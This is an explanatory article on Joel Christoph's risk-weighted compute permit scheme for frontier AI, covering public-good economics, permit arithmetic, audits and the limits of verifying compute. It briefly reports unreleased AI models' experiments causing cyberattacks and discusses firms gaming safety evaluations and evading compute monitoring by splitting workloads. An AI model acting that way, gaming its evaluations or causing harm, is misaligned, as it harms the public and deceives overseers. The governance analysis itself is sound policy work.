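# Joel Christoph on AI safety as a public good, compute permits and international coordination

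## Joel Christoph's work and the public-good problem in AI safety

Joel Naoki Christoph is a French-Japanese economist who works on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. His most detailed proposal is a market in permits for computing power. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph (2026) argued that a regulator should cap the computing power available for the highest-stakes AI training and let developers trade the right to use it. Under his proposal, safer developers would need fewer permits.

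Compute means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs, or in chip-hours. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The proposal rests on an idea much older than AI, that people spend too little on things whose benefits go mostly to others. According to Christoph, over 60 countries now have a national strategy for AI, and hundreds of firms have made voluntary pledges about safety. But each firm still decides largely for itself how much to spend on safety, because the pledges didn't change its incentives.

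### Career and stated motives

Most of the public information about Christoph's career comes from short, mostly undated biographies on the websites of organisations that have worked with him. An older, undated biography from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, describes him as a PhD student in economics at the European University Institute in Italy, with completed economics degrees from that institute, the Barcelona School of Economics and University College London. An undated Harvard Kennedy School biography lists him as a PhD researcher at the same institute and a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at the school's Carr-Ryan Center. His project there concerns the point at which people depend so heavily on AI platforms that opting out is no longer a real choice.

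As of 6 March 2026, he was still a PhD researcher and had become a fellow at the School of Government of the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) in Jakarta, according to Salzburg Global's *Joel Naoki Christoph*. His doctoral subject was "incentive-compatible" oversight of compute, meaning rules that make compliance serve each party's own interest. Globethics' *Joel Christoph*, a biography for a 2026 fellowship, states that he "holds graduate degrees in economics" from the European University Institute and Barcelona and doesn't mention a doctorate in progress. That doesn't establish that he has finished it, because the older biography already credited him with a completed degree from the institute while he was a PhD student there.

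Globethics also lists a past Summer Fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and names Christoph as co-founder of the Equiano Institute, which builds capacity for AI governance in Africa. Harvard describes him as the founder of 10Billion.org, a network for global cooperation, while Globethics calls him a co-founder. An undated page from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), *Joel Christoph*, lists him as a Winter Research Fellow studying how the European Union's AI Act may influence standards and company behaviour outside the EU. He has also worked on regional security in Europe and Asia.

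In *Joel Christoph*, an undated statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, Christoph explains why he works on AI. He writes that AI could help solve global problems but poses "existential risks if not developed thoughtfully with robust safety considerations". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He wants advanced AI to stay under human control, and he lists international agreements, joint research, standards, monitoring and enforcement as subjects to study. He mentions economic incentives in one sentence, where he calls them and intellectual property "crucial levers".

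It is more a statement of interests than an argument, since Christoph offers no estimate of the risk and no design for the levers. He does offer a design in the permit article, but he argues for it there on the grounds of weak incentives, misuse and the concentration of AI development in a handful of firms, not existential risk. A reader can therefore accept the proposal without sharing his view of the worst outcomes.

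### Why states and firms underpay for safety

Economists call something a public good when one party's use of it doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares public goods with other kinds of goods. Its sixteen authors are from Oxford, Concordia AI (an organisation based in Beijing and Singapore) and elsewhere, and do not include Christoph. The paper's examples are as follows.

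| | A provider can keep others out | Nobody can easily keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **One party's use leaves as much for others** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

Public goods are prone to free riding, which means enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it. Suppose that ten states would each gain 3 from a safety measure that costs 10, such as a public set of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. (These figures are illustrative and are not Christoph's.) A state that paid alone would spend 10 to gain 3, so no state pays, even though the ten together would gain 30 at a cost of 10.

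Sharing the cost partly solves the problem. If all ten states pay 1 each, each comes out 2 ahead. But any one of them does better by staying out, because the other nine would still find the measure worthwhile at about 1.1 each, and the absent state would keep its full benefit of 3. The remaining states have the same incentive to leave until only four are paying. Four states pay 2.5 each and come out 0.5 ahead, but three would have to pay about 3.3 each, more than they would gain. A bargain can therefore hold with four states paying and six free-riding, provided that the four find each other and each believes the measure will collapse without it.

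The result changes if one state gains 12, because it would then pay the whole 10 itself and the other nine would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues, following the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a "privileged group". They think great powers might sometimes provide AI safety this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly suit themselves, but add that great powers acting without coordination could also contribute to a race.

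Other safety measures work only if everyone adopts them. Blomquist and colleagues call these "weakest link" cases and give the example of basic monitoring wherever firms develop or deploy AI, because an unsafe system built in one country can harm people in all of them. Suppose the totals are the same as in the earlier example, but each state spends 1 and gains 3 only if all ten spend their share. No state then profits by staying out, because it would lose its own benefit too. Each will pay if it trusts the other nine to pay, and refuse if it doubts even one. Inspections would probably help these states more than subsidies, because what they lack is assurance about each other.

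Firms face a version of the same problem because their decisions create externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision. A developer that trains a risky model collects the revenue, while much of any resulting harm would fall on others. Competitors and the public also get much of the benefit when a developer pays for safety research. Blomquist and colleagues see these externalities as a reason for markets to supply too little safety.

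The usual remedies are to charge for the harm and to pay for the benefit. Christoph's proposal does some of both, since developers would pay more for riskier training and the proceeds of permit auctions could fund safety work. This is an economist's reading, though. In the article, Christoph writes about incentives but does not use the terms "externality" or "free riding".

Christoph uses the language of public goods in more than one sense. The Harvard Kennedy School describes 10Billion.org as "a movement for global public goods". Globethics reports that at ERIA he studies AI and the digital economy as "regional public goods", whose benefits neighbouring countries share. His Harvard project aims at "advancing the global public good", which here means the general welfare, whether or not anyone can be excluded from it. He uses the term once in the permit article, where he says auction revenue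 could pay for audit capacity, evaluation infrastructure and "safety-relevant public goods" in countries that lack them. He doesn't say which goods he means, or argue there that AI safety as a whole is a public good.

### Which parts of safety are public goods

Others had made that larger claim before him. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of leading Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Venice calling on the world to "recognize AI safety as a global public good". A Chinese report with nearly that phrase as its title had come out at a conference in Shanghai two months earlier. Blomquist and colleagues compared these texts with two others from September 2024, the Manhattan Declaration (by a group of AI researchers and policy specialists) and the final report of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. They found that the four texts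 described different goods. The good was mainly technical safety protocols and ways to verify them in the Venice statement, scientific understanding in the Manhattan Declaration, and the capacity to govern in the Chinese report. The UN report included several of these.

The disagreement matters because the case for collective funding depends on the type of good. Published research best fits the definition of a public good. A paper on detecting deceptive behaviour in a model remains just as useful to other laboratories after one has read it, and once it is public, its authors can't keep anyone from using it. Evaluation methods, meaning procedures for testing what a model can do and how it behaves, fit nearly as well if their makers release them. So do incident-response protocols. Patents and trade secrets can restrict access to such knowledge for a time, which turns it into a club good. Christoph's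 other "crucial lever", intellectual property, is therefore awkward for safety, because stronger rights would reward the inventor but slow the spread of the invention.

But producing the knowledge takes scarce specialists, money and compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of one AI laboratory that divides its compute among research on stronger models, safety research and paying customers. In the starting scenario, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Any extra compute for safety has to come from the other two uses, so the laboratory gives up either progress or customer service to produce something that its rivals can use for free once it is published. Because it has only one laboratory, the model illustrates this private trade-off but not free riding.

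Safeguards inside one firm's product fit the definition badly. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack runs on the firm's own servers, the firm can keep its design secret, and a competitor gets no use out of it. Customers who want a well-behaved product may pay for it. But the possible victims of the attack never bought the product, and the firm could not withhold the protection from them. "Externality" is the more useful concept here. The public has an interest in the firm installing the filter, whether or not the firm shares it, and the protection is worth less if an attacker can switch to another company's unguarded model.

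Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states that build frontier AI by making safety everybody's job. They also fear that firms would invest less in safety research if they expected to have to give away the results. Permits seem less likely to cause either problem, although Christoph doesn't make the comparison. The developer that runs the training has to hold the permits, and a fund financed by permit auctions could pay for public research without requiring firms to share their own.

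Ten identical states also poorly represent the real world, where a few countries develop the most advanced systems and the rest mostly import them. Blomquist and colleagues note that poorer countries may think safety requirements would slow their development, much as they thought emissions limits would in the climate negotiations. Blomquist and colleagues favour building up from national and regional arrangements, and point out that international rules for nuclear, aviation and food safety grew out of domestic ones. This partly supports Christoph's interest in regional public goods, though nuclear and aviation regulators had decades to develop their rules.

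### When safety knowledge also raises capability

The hardest problem for the public-good framing is that some safety research makes AI systems more powerful as well as safer. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Better interpretability tools may help overseers catch dangerous behaviour, but may also help developers build more sophisticated and riskier applications. They say researchers can separate some safety work from capability, including shutdown mechanisms, access controls, incident procedures and tools for detecting harmful content. Improvements in reliability and much of the research on aligning models with human intentions are harder to separate. Evaluation varies, because some tests need little more than a good protocol while others need an advanced AI system to run them.

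This overlap gives governments a reason to keep safety knowledge to themselves, because sharing a technique may strengthen a rival. A state that fears the rival more than an accident will withhold techniques that would make everyone safer. The overlap also gives firms room for "safety-washing", or presenting capability work as safety work. Any fund or rule that rewards safety spending depends on distinguishing the two, which Gan regards as harder than measuring how much compute a laboratory uses. In Gan's simulations, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share of compute for safety before anyone knows how well the research will work. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, because the spillover changes that loss.

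The overlap does help with funding, though. Customers want reliable models, so a firm has commercial reasons to pay for research that improves reliability and needs less outside encouragement to do so. Work with little commercial return, such as independent tests and shared records of incidents, is the most likely to go unfunded. Christoph's list of uses for auction revenue includes two items of this kind, audit capacity and evaluation infrastructure. Audit capacity is not strictly a public good, however, because an auditor who spends a week on one firm's training run cannot spend that week on another's. A fund would have to keep paying for auditors as the number of training runs grew, whereas it could pay for a published test once and let every country use it.

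## How risk-weighted compute permits would work

Christoph proposes a form of cap-and-trade, in which a regulator limits the total amount of an activity, issues permits up to that limit and lets holders trade them. He bases the proposal on the European Union's carbon emissions market, which has run since 2005, and adds a discount for safer developers.

An undated biography at Tech Policy Press lists "mechanism design for AI oversight" among Christoph's research subjects. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write incentive-compatible rules, like those in his doctoral research. The permit scheme fits that description, but Christoph explains how it works in three paragraphs and gives no numbers, so the permit figures in the examples below are invented.

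### Which training runs need permits

The regulator first decides which training runs count as high-stakes. Christoph would identify these runs by compute thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which a rule applies, and by "related signals of capability" that he doesn't specify. The regulator then caps the compute available for those runs over a set period, and developers obtain permits that each cover a unit of compute.

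Compute thresholds already exist in law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a threshold mostly identifies which models need a closer look. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a way to trigger further scrutiny, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on them, because training compute is a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Under Christoph's scheme, by contrast, every additional unit of compute above the threshold requires more permits, so any mismatch between compute and risk would affect the price of each run as well as which runs are inspected.

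The regulator would also have to revise the definition as the technology changes. Early rules were based on the compute used for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that two other uses of compute have since become more important: reinforcement learning, which is a different kind of training, and running the finished model while it works on an answer.

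The permit scheme also needs a rule for which work inside a run should count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for a way of counting that limits gaming without discouraging responsible risk management, and the permit scheme has the same problem. If a developer needs permits for the compute it spends on testing a model for dangerous behaviour, the scheme charges for work it is supposed to encourage. But exempting that compute would give firms a reason to describe other work as safety testing.

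The case for stepping in this early grew stronger in the summer of 2026, when AI companies' experiments led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the models involved had not yet been released to the public, so rules that begin at release would have come too late. A training permit would bring the regulator in sooner, but it would not have prevented the attacks by itself. MacCarthy and Beier blame the attacks on inadequate development and testing procedures, so evaluators judging a firm's safeguards would have to look at how it contains its models during tests.

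### The multiplier and the market

For each training run, an independent evaluation sets a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits needed. The developer multiplies its planned compute by this multiplier to find how many permits it must hold.

Suppose the cap is 100 permits and two firms each plan to use 50 units of compute. Firm A has good safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, while Firm B has weaker ones and a multiplier of 1.4.

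| | Planned compute | Multiplier | Permits needed | Multiplier after B improves | Permits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.8 | 40 |
| **Firm B** | 50 | 1.4 | 70 | 1.2 | 60 |
| **Total** | 100 | | 110 | | 100 |

At first the firms are 10 permits short. If B adds safeguards that cut its multiplier to 1.2, the shortage disappears. At a price of $2 million a permit, B also saves $20 million, so it gains if the safeguards cost less than that. Christoph says this turns safety into a "costed input".

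B's improvement would probably lower the price too, since permits would no longer be scarce. A would then pay less for its 40 permits without having done anything. But a lower price would make the next round of safeguards less profitable for both.

Christoph mentions permit auctions but doesn't say whether the regulator would auction every permit. If the regulator gave each firm 50 permits for free, A could sell its 10 spare permits to B for $20 million. B would then hold 60, enough for about 43 units of compute at its old multiplier or all 50 at its new one. A would earn money from being safer, and B could do a larger training run by lowering its multiplier.

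Trading also favors firms with low multipliers when they compete for compute. At $2 million a permit, A pays $1.6 million in permits for each unit of compute, while B pays $2.8 million at its original multiplier. B will outbid A only if the compute is worth at least 1.75 times as much to B as to A. Christoph expects the market to direct scarce compute to the "highest-value uses", but value here means willingness to pay, so a rich firm with a multiplier of 3 could still go ahead if it bought enough permits.

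Under authorisation, by contrast, a regulator can refuse permission. Belfield (2025) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only developers who submit to oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier systems. The two approaches are compatible, because a regulator could set a minimum standard that firms cannot pay to avoid and use permits to reward those that exceed it. Christoph allows for this, since he presents permits as one layer of governance alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications.

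A permit market might also have too few traders. Belfield wrote in July 2025 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Even if runs have become more frequent since, there would be far fewer buyers than in the carbon market, which covers thousands of power stations and factories. With so few buyers, a company could realistically hoard permits. Once B needs only 60 permits, it could buy 80 and leave 20 unused. A would then have only 20, enough for half of its planned run, and the hoarding would cost B $40 million. Limits on holdings would help, as would a rule that unused permits expire.

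Permits also differ from contracts for compute itself. According to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*, startups and exchanges want to create markets in future compute use so that data centre operators can set clearer prices and lenders can better value the facilities they finance. Such a contract might guarantee a developer chips at a known price, but the developer would still need permits before starting a regulated run.

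### Who sets the multiplier, and what the cap limits

Christoph prefers regulating compute to regulating what models can do, because compute is a physical quantity and judging capabilities is partly subjective. But the multiplier also depends on subjective judgement. In the example, B needs 75 percent more permits than A for the same amount of compute, only because evaluators judged the two firms' safeguards differently. This seriously weakens the argument that permits avoid such judgements. It is less of a problem for the scheme itself, since a price on compute alone would give neither firm a reason to become safer.

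Christoph writes that independent evaluations would "inform" the multiplier. He doesn't say who would set it or who would pay the evaluators. If developers could choose who evaluated them, evaluators with a reputation for low multipliers would get more business.

Timing is also a problem, because a developer needs its permits before training, when there is no finished model to test. Evaluators could set a provisional multiplier based on the firm's security, earlier models and plans. If tests of the finished model then showed that B's multiplier should have been 1.4 instead of 1.2, B would owe another 10 permits. By then it would already have the model, and there might be no permits left to buy.

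Christoph describes a cap on the compute available for high-stakes runs, but his multipliers would make it a cap on risk-weighted compute. If every firm improved until its multiplier was 0.5, the same 100 permits would allow 200 units of compute. The physical total could keep growing as long as evaluations kept improving.

That may be what he intends. If a multiplier of 0.5 really means half the risk per unit, 200 units are no more dangerous than 100 units at a multiplier of 1. But if firms had only learned to do well in evaluations, the risk would have doubled under an unchanged cap. Under this arithmetic, one run of 200 units also counts the same as four runs of 50, although the single run could produce a much more capable model.

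A regulator could limit the growth by setting a minimum multiplier. With a minimum of 0.8, for example, 100 permits could cover at most 125 units. The regulator could also set a separate ceiling on physical compute, or on the size of any one run.

Evaluators could instead grade on a curve, adjusting all multipliers so that the compute-weighted average stays at 1. This would hold total physical compute at 100 units, but it would discourage firms from sharing safety research. A firm's multiplier would rise whenever its rivals became safer, so it would lose by publishing a technique they could use. Under fixed standards, a firm that buys permits gains a little when a rival adopts its technique, because the rival then needs fewer permits and the price falls. This is a good reason to prefer fixed standards and a separate ceiling in a scheme meant to correct free riding.

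### Audits and penalties

Christoph would enforce the rules through random audits and penalties that rise with repeated offences, rather than have regulators police every run in real time. The aim is to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

Economists usually express that aim as a condition, which Christoph doesn't state himself:

pF ≥ G

Here p is the chance of detection, F is the total a firm pays if caught, including the permits it should have bought, and G is what it gains by evading. If B can save $20 million by hiding part of a run and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, F must be at least $200 million. The minimum would fall to $40 million if the chance were 50 percent and rise to $1 billion if it were 2 percent.

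Existing penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting from developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that the law's penalties go up to $1 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, a $1 million penalty deters only violations that would gain the developer up to $100,000. SB 53 punishes different offences, so this compares only the size of the penalties.

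The chance of detection, p, depends on how often auditors look and how much they find. If they audit a fifth of runs and catch half the violations in those runs, p is 10 percent. Random audits make sense for a regulator with thousands of factories to watch, but a compute regulator with only a few frontier runs a year could probably audit all of them. That would raise p to 50 percent and cut the necessary penalty by four fifths.

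Escalating penalties also work better when offences are frequent. If auditors have a 10 percent chance of detecting each violation, they will take ten runs on average to first catch a firm that cheats on every run, or five years at two runs a year. A mild first penalty would therefore do little to deter cheating, however harsh the second was.

The gain from evasion could also be much larger than the price of the missing permits. If skipping them brought a product to market months earlier and that lead was worth $1 billion, the penalty would have to be $10 billion if the chance of detection was 10 percent. Some developers couldn't pay that. Banning them from holding permits for a few years might deter them more effectively, because they would lose the lead they gained by cheating.

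Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give some idea of what auditors might detect. In their plan for verifying a slowdown in AI development, each company would log all its compute in GPU-hours, along with details such as the type of work and the chips used. They concede that their basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Whether that is good enough for permits depends on what the 6 percent is a share of. Six percent of B's 50-unit run is 3 units. But if B used 500 units across all its work, 6 percent of the total would be 30 units, more than half the run.

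Current US practice is far from this. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the companies' own boards handle the audits, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. In the condition above, F is close to zero apart from reputational damage and ordinary legal liability.

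### The carbon market and bank capital

Christoph's main evidence that such a market can work is the EU carbon market. By his account, regulators issued too many permits at first, prices crashed, and critics called the market a failure. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions covered by the scheme have now fallen by roughly 47 percent.

Emissions fell 47 percent under the scheme, but the scheme may not have caused all of the fall. Over the same years European governments subsidised wind and solar power, and recessions reduced industrial output. To isolate the market's effect, researchers would have to compare the plants it covers with similar plants outside it, and Christoph cites no such comparison. His figure supports the claim that a badly calibrated market can survive and that emissions can fall under it. A regulator couldn't use the figure to estimate how much a given permit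 price would improve safety.

The early failure is more instructive because it shows the risk of issuing too many permits. If the regulator in the example had issued 120 permits when the firms needed only 110, the surplus would have pushed the price towards zero. B would then have lost its $20 million reward for better safeguards.

Setting the right cap is probably harder for AI than for carbon. The energy used to train frontier models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2020, according to figures from the research organisation Epoch AI quoted in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). If demand for permits grew at that rate, a cap that matched this year's demand would cover only about 42 percent of next year's. The regulator would soon face heavy pressure to loosen it. Carbon regulators know that they want emissions to fall, whereas Christoph doesn't say whether the compute cap should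 shrink over time, stay the same or grow.

Bornstein and Bedi explain that carbon markets usually let companies save unused allowances for later years. Copying this rule for compute permits would be risky. Saving allowances does little harm with carbon dioxide because a tonne does about the same damage whenever a factory emits it. But if A saved its 40 permits a year for three years, it could use all 120 on a single run of 150 units, three times the size of the run it had planned.

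Christoph warns against taking the analogy too far, because "compute is not harm". For the risk weights he draws on banking, where they do the same job as his multiplier. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with their own capital, and require more for riskier loans. Under an 8 percent requirement, a $100 million loan with a full risk weight needs $8 million of capital, while one with a weight of 50 percent needs $4 million.

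Christoph acknowledges that the banking rules involve trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement. International rules, for example, allowed large banks to estimate risks with their own models, which encouraged gaming by rewarding low estimates. Regulators later limited how far a bank's models could reduce its capital requirement. A minimum multiplier would similarly limit the benefit of a flattering evaluation. Christoph's evaluators would at least be independent of the firms they assess.

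Banks, however, make many loans, and some default every year, so supervisors can check the weights against actual losses. AI evaluators have no such record for catastrophic accidents, but they might learn something from smaller ones. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. If regulators could see those records, they could at least check whether firms with low multipliers had fewer incidents.

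Christoph's answer to all these difficulties is that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". This is plausible when the errors are moderate. If evaluators gave B a multiplier of 1.3 when it deserved 1.4, B would pay too little but would still gain by improving. The claim fails if the errors give firms the wrong incentive, for example if a firm can lower its multiplier more cheaply by preparing for the evaluation than by making its models safer. Firms would then spend money on test preparation, and the firm best at it would get the most compute. Governments could also use authorisation or fixed safety standards instead of a price. Christoph's argument works well against voluntary pledges, but he would need a separate one to show that permits are better than a licence.

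### A cap on deployment instead

Bornstein and Bedi published their own cap-and-trade scheme in January 2026, a month before Christoph's article, and it differs from his in almost every design choice. It would cover the compute that companies use to run models for customers, but not training. It aims to cut energy use and help smaller companies compete. Bornstein and Bedi reject a general cap on compute for AI development as harsh, unrealistic and damaging to leading research. Christoph's narrower cap would apply only to high-stakes runs, but those include much of the research they want to protect.

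They would also give allowances away. Carbon regulators often do this so that companies don't move to places with weaker rules, and Bornstein and Bedi expect "AI leakage" if developers have to pay. Each company's allowance would be

A = O × B × C

where O is the amount of computation the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power each calculation should need, and C is an adjustment for the individual company. A company that performs 100 units of computation, with a benchmark of 1 and no adjustment, would receive 100 allowances. If it needed only 0.8 units of power for each unit of computation, it would use 80 and could sell 20. The adjustment C is the nearest thing in their formula to Christoph's multiplier, and a regulator could in principle use it to reward safety. Bornstein and Bedi describe it as a way to favour clean energy or penalise past violations.

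They prove that a company in their model will use less compute under their scheme, because each unit takes up an allowance it could have sold. Each extra unit of compute benefits the company less than the last, and the company pays a running cost a per unit and can trade allowances at a price b. Without the scheme it uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units, where k describes how quickly the benefit tapers off. With the scheme it uses (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and a is 0.01, a price of 0.03 cuts its use from 10 units to 5.

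The proof assumes that allowances have a positive price, but over-allocation drives the price to zero. It also assumes that each company's allowance is fixed for the year. Under the proposed formula, however, companies that perform more computation receive more allowances. The total can therefore grow with the industry, and a company has some reason to compute more now so that it receives more allowances later.

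*Risk Tokens: Economic Security in AI Safety*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, combines elements of both schemes by classifying and pricing risky uses of models after training. The charge would then fall closer to the misuse itself than it does under Christoph's permits. But the proposal would not cover accidents during development, and someone would have to judge a huge number of individual uses instead of a few training runs a year.

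## Whether compute can be counted and still tracks risk

Christoph prefers to regulate compute rather than capabilities because compute is "metered, logged and billed". Christoph writes that cloud providers already track usage to the chip-hour, so an outsider could verify the figure much as an inspector measures emissions at a smokestack.

For a permit market to work, the regulator has to be able to count the compute of every relevant run, including runs outside the commercial cloud, and more compute has to mean more danger. Counting looks feasible when developers cooperate. The case that more compute means more danger is weaker, and evidence published in late 2026 weakened it further.

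### Why compute looked governable

The standard case for regulating compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues at OpenAI, GovAI and several universities. They argued that compute has four useful properties. It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to provide chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model once it leaks. It is also quantifiable, and its supply is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating key steps in making the chips.

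Christoph makes a similar point with electricity, citing an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use more than 945 by 2030. An industry of that size is hard to hide, though regulators can learn little about any single training run from the total.

Sastry and colleagues also listed reasons why regulating compute might fail. Algorithms and hardware improve, some narrow models are dangerous despite using little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them.

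### What a regulator can count today

Cloud bills record chip-hours, while the legal thresholds use operations, and converting one into the other requires knowing how close to full speed the chips ran. Suppose a developer rents six million chip-hours on chips that can each perform up to 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 30 percent of that speed, the run uses about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU's threshold of 10^25. At 60 percent, it uses about 1.3 × 10^25 and is over the threshold, though the bill is the same. A regulator could avoid this problem by issuing permits in chip-hours, weighted by type of chip.

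Gaps in coverage are harder to fix. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement into four levels of readiness, from deployable now to speculative. Five of the monitoring mechanisms are directly relevant to permits.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Cloud usage and billing records** | Deployable now | They omit privately owned data centres and don't add up use across providers |
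| **Software that recognises AI training from power and network use** | Deployable now where providers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| **Identity checks on large customers** | Near-term | Providers would have to share information with one another |
| **Electricity monitoring** | Deployable now for rough detection | It can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing by itself |
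| **Counters built into chips** | Needs research and development | No working prototype exists |

Billing records are a good basis for permits when a developer trains on one company's cloud, but they are of little use when the developer owns the data centre, because it then keeps the only records. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

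Outside inspectors could partly make up for this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it allocates its compute and announced that it would host evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Inspectors with such access could compare a company's permit declaration with its internal logs. But Anthropic volunteered to host evaluators, and the developers most likely to under-report are the least likely to do the same.

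Christoph says that splitting workloads to stay below thresholds is an unsolved problem. A legal rule can address part of it by counting all the compute that goes into one model, wherever the developer bought it, so that splitting a run doesn't change how many permits it needs. Ansari describes a proposal under which each provider would track a customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That works within one provider, but to enforce the rule across providers, the regulator would need a shared register to add up their totals.

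Chips with built-in counters would close more of these gaps, since they would also work in private data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into sufficient use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Christoph describes the next two to three years as a narrow window for setting up governance, so a scheme that started in that window would have to rely on bills, declarations and inspections.

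The prospects for finding undeclared facilities are similar. Ansari notes that heat signatures and electricity use can reveal large data centres, but no published study reports how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. Ansari also finds that the tools most useful for checking an international agreement are the least mature, and argues for hardware that reveals tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. Revealing tampering would probably be enough for permits, because Christoph's scheme depends on penalising violators who are caught. But it would not help with data centres that inspectors never find, and these can be smaller if dangerous models need less compute.

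### The same capability for less compute

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave the clearest evidence yet that they do need less compute. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, notes that 10^26 operations is the threshold in both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run.

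The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and these may be the most important models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, one user called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure is compatible with Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations, and that the more dangerous capabilities may still require that much. Anthropic hasn't published the per-model figures that would show whether its largest models passed that threshold.

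Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the requirement falls. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and fitted the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain in capability from additional compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. For a fixed level of capability, the compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

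The middle row below shows this rate applied to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today. The threefold rate is an older estimate from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Ho and colleagues found the ninefold rate when they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. The projections are not theirs or Christoph's.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until below 10^25 |
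|---|---|---|---|
| **Threefold** | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| **Sixfold** | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| **Ninefold** | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |

At the central rate, a developer two years from now could reproduce today's capability with just over a quarter of the compute that triggers the EU's extra duties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Together with sixfold yearly efficiency gains, that would cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two.

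These numbers are rough. Ho and colleagues derived k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their range for the yearly gain is 1 (no gain) to 50. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In that case, the requirement would fall more slowly as runs shrink.

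Recent data suggest the error could also go the other way. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting unseen text after pre-training has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Larger runs also reduce this prediction error, so efficiency hasn't necessarily improved seven times faster, but a rate estimated in 2025 may well be out of date.

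Efficiency gains also loosen the cap. If a regulator issued permits for 100 units of compute every year, next year's 100 units would achieve what takes 600 units today. Models could therefore keep getting more capable under a cap that held physical compute constant.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

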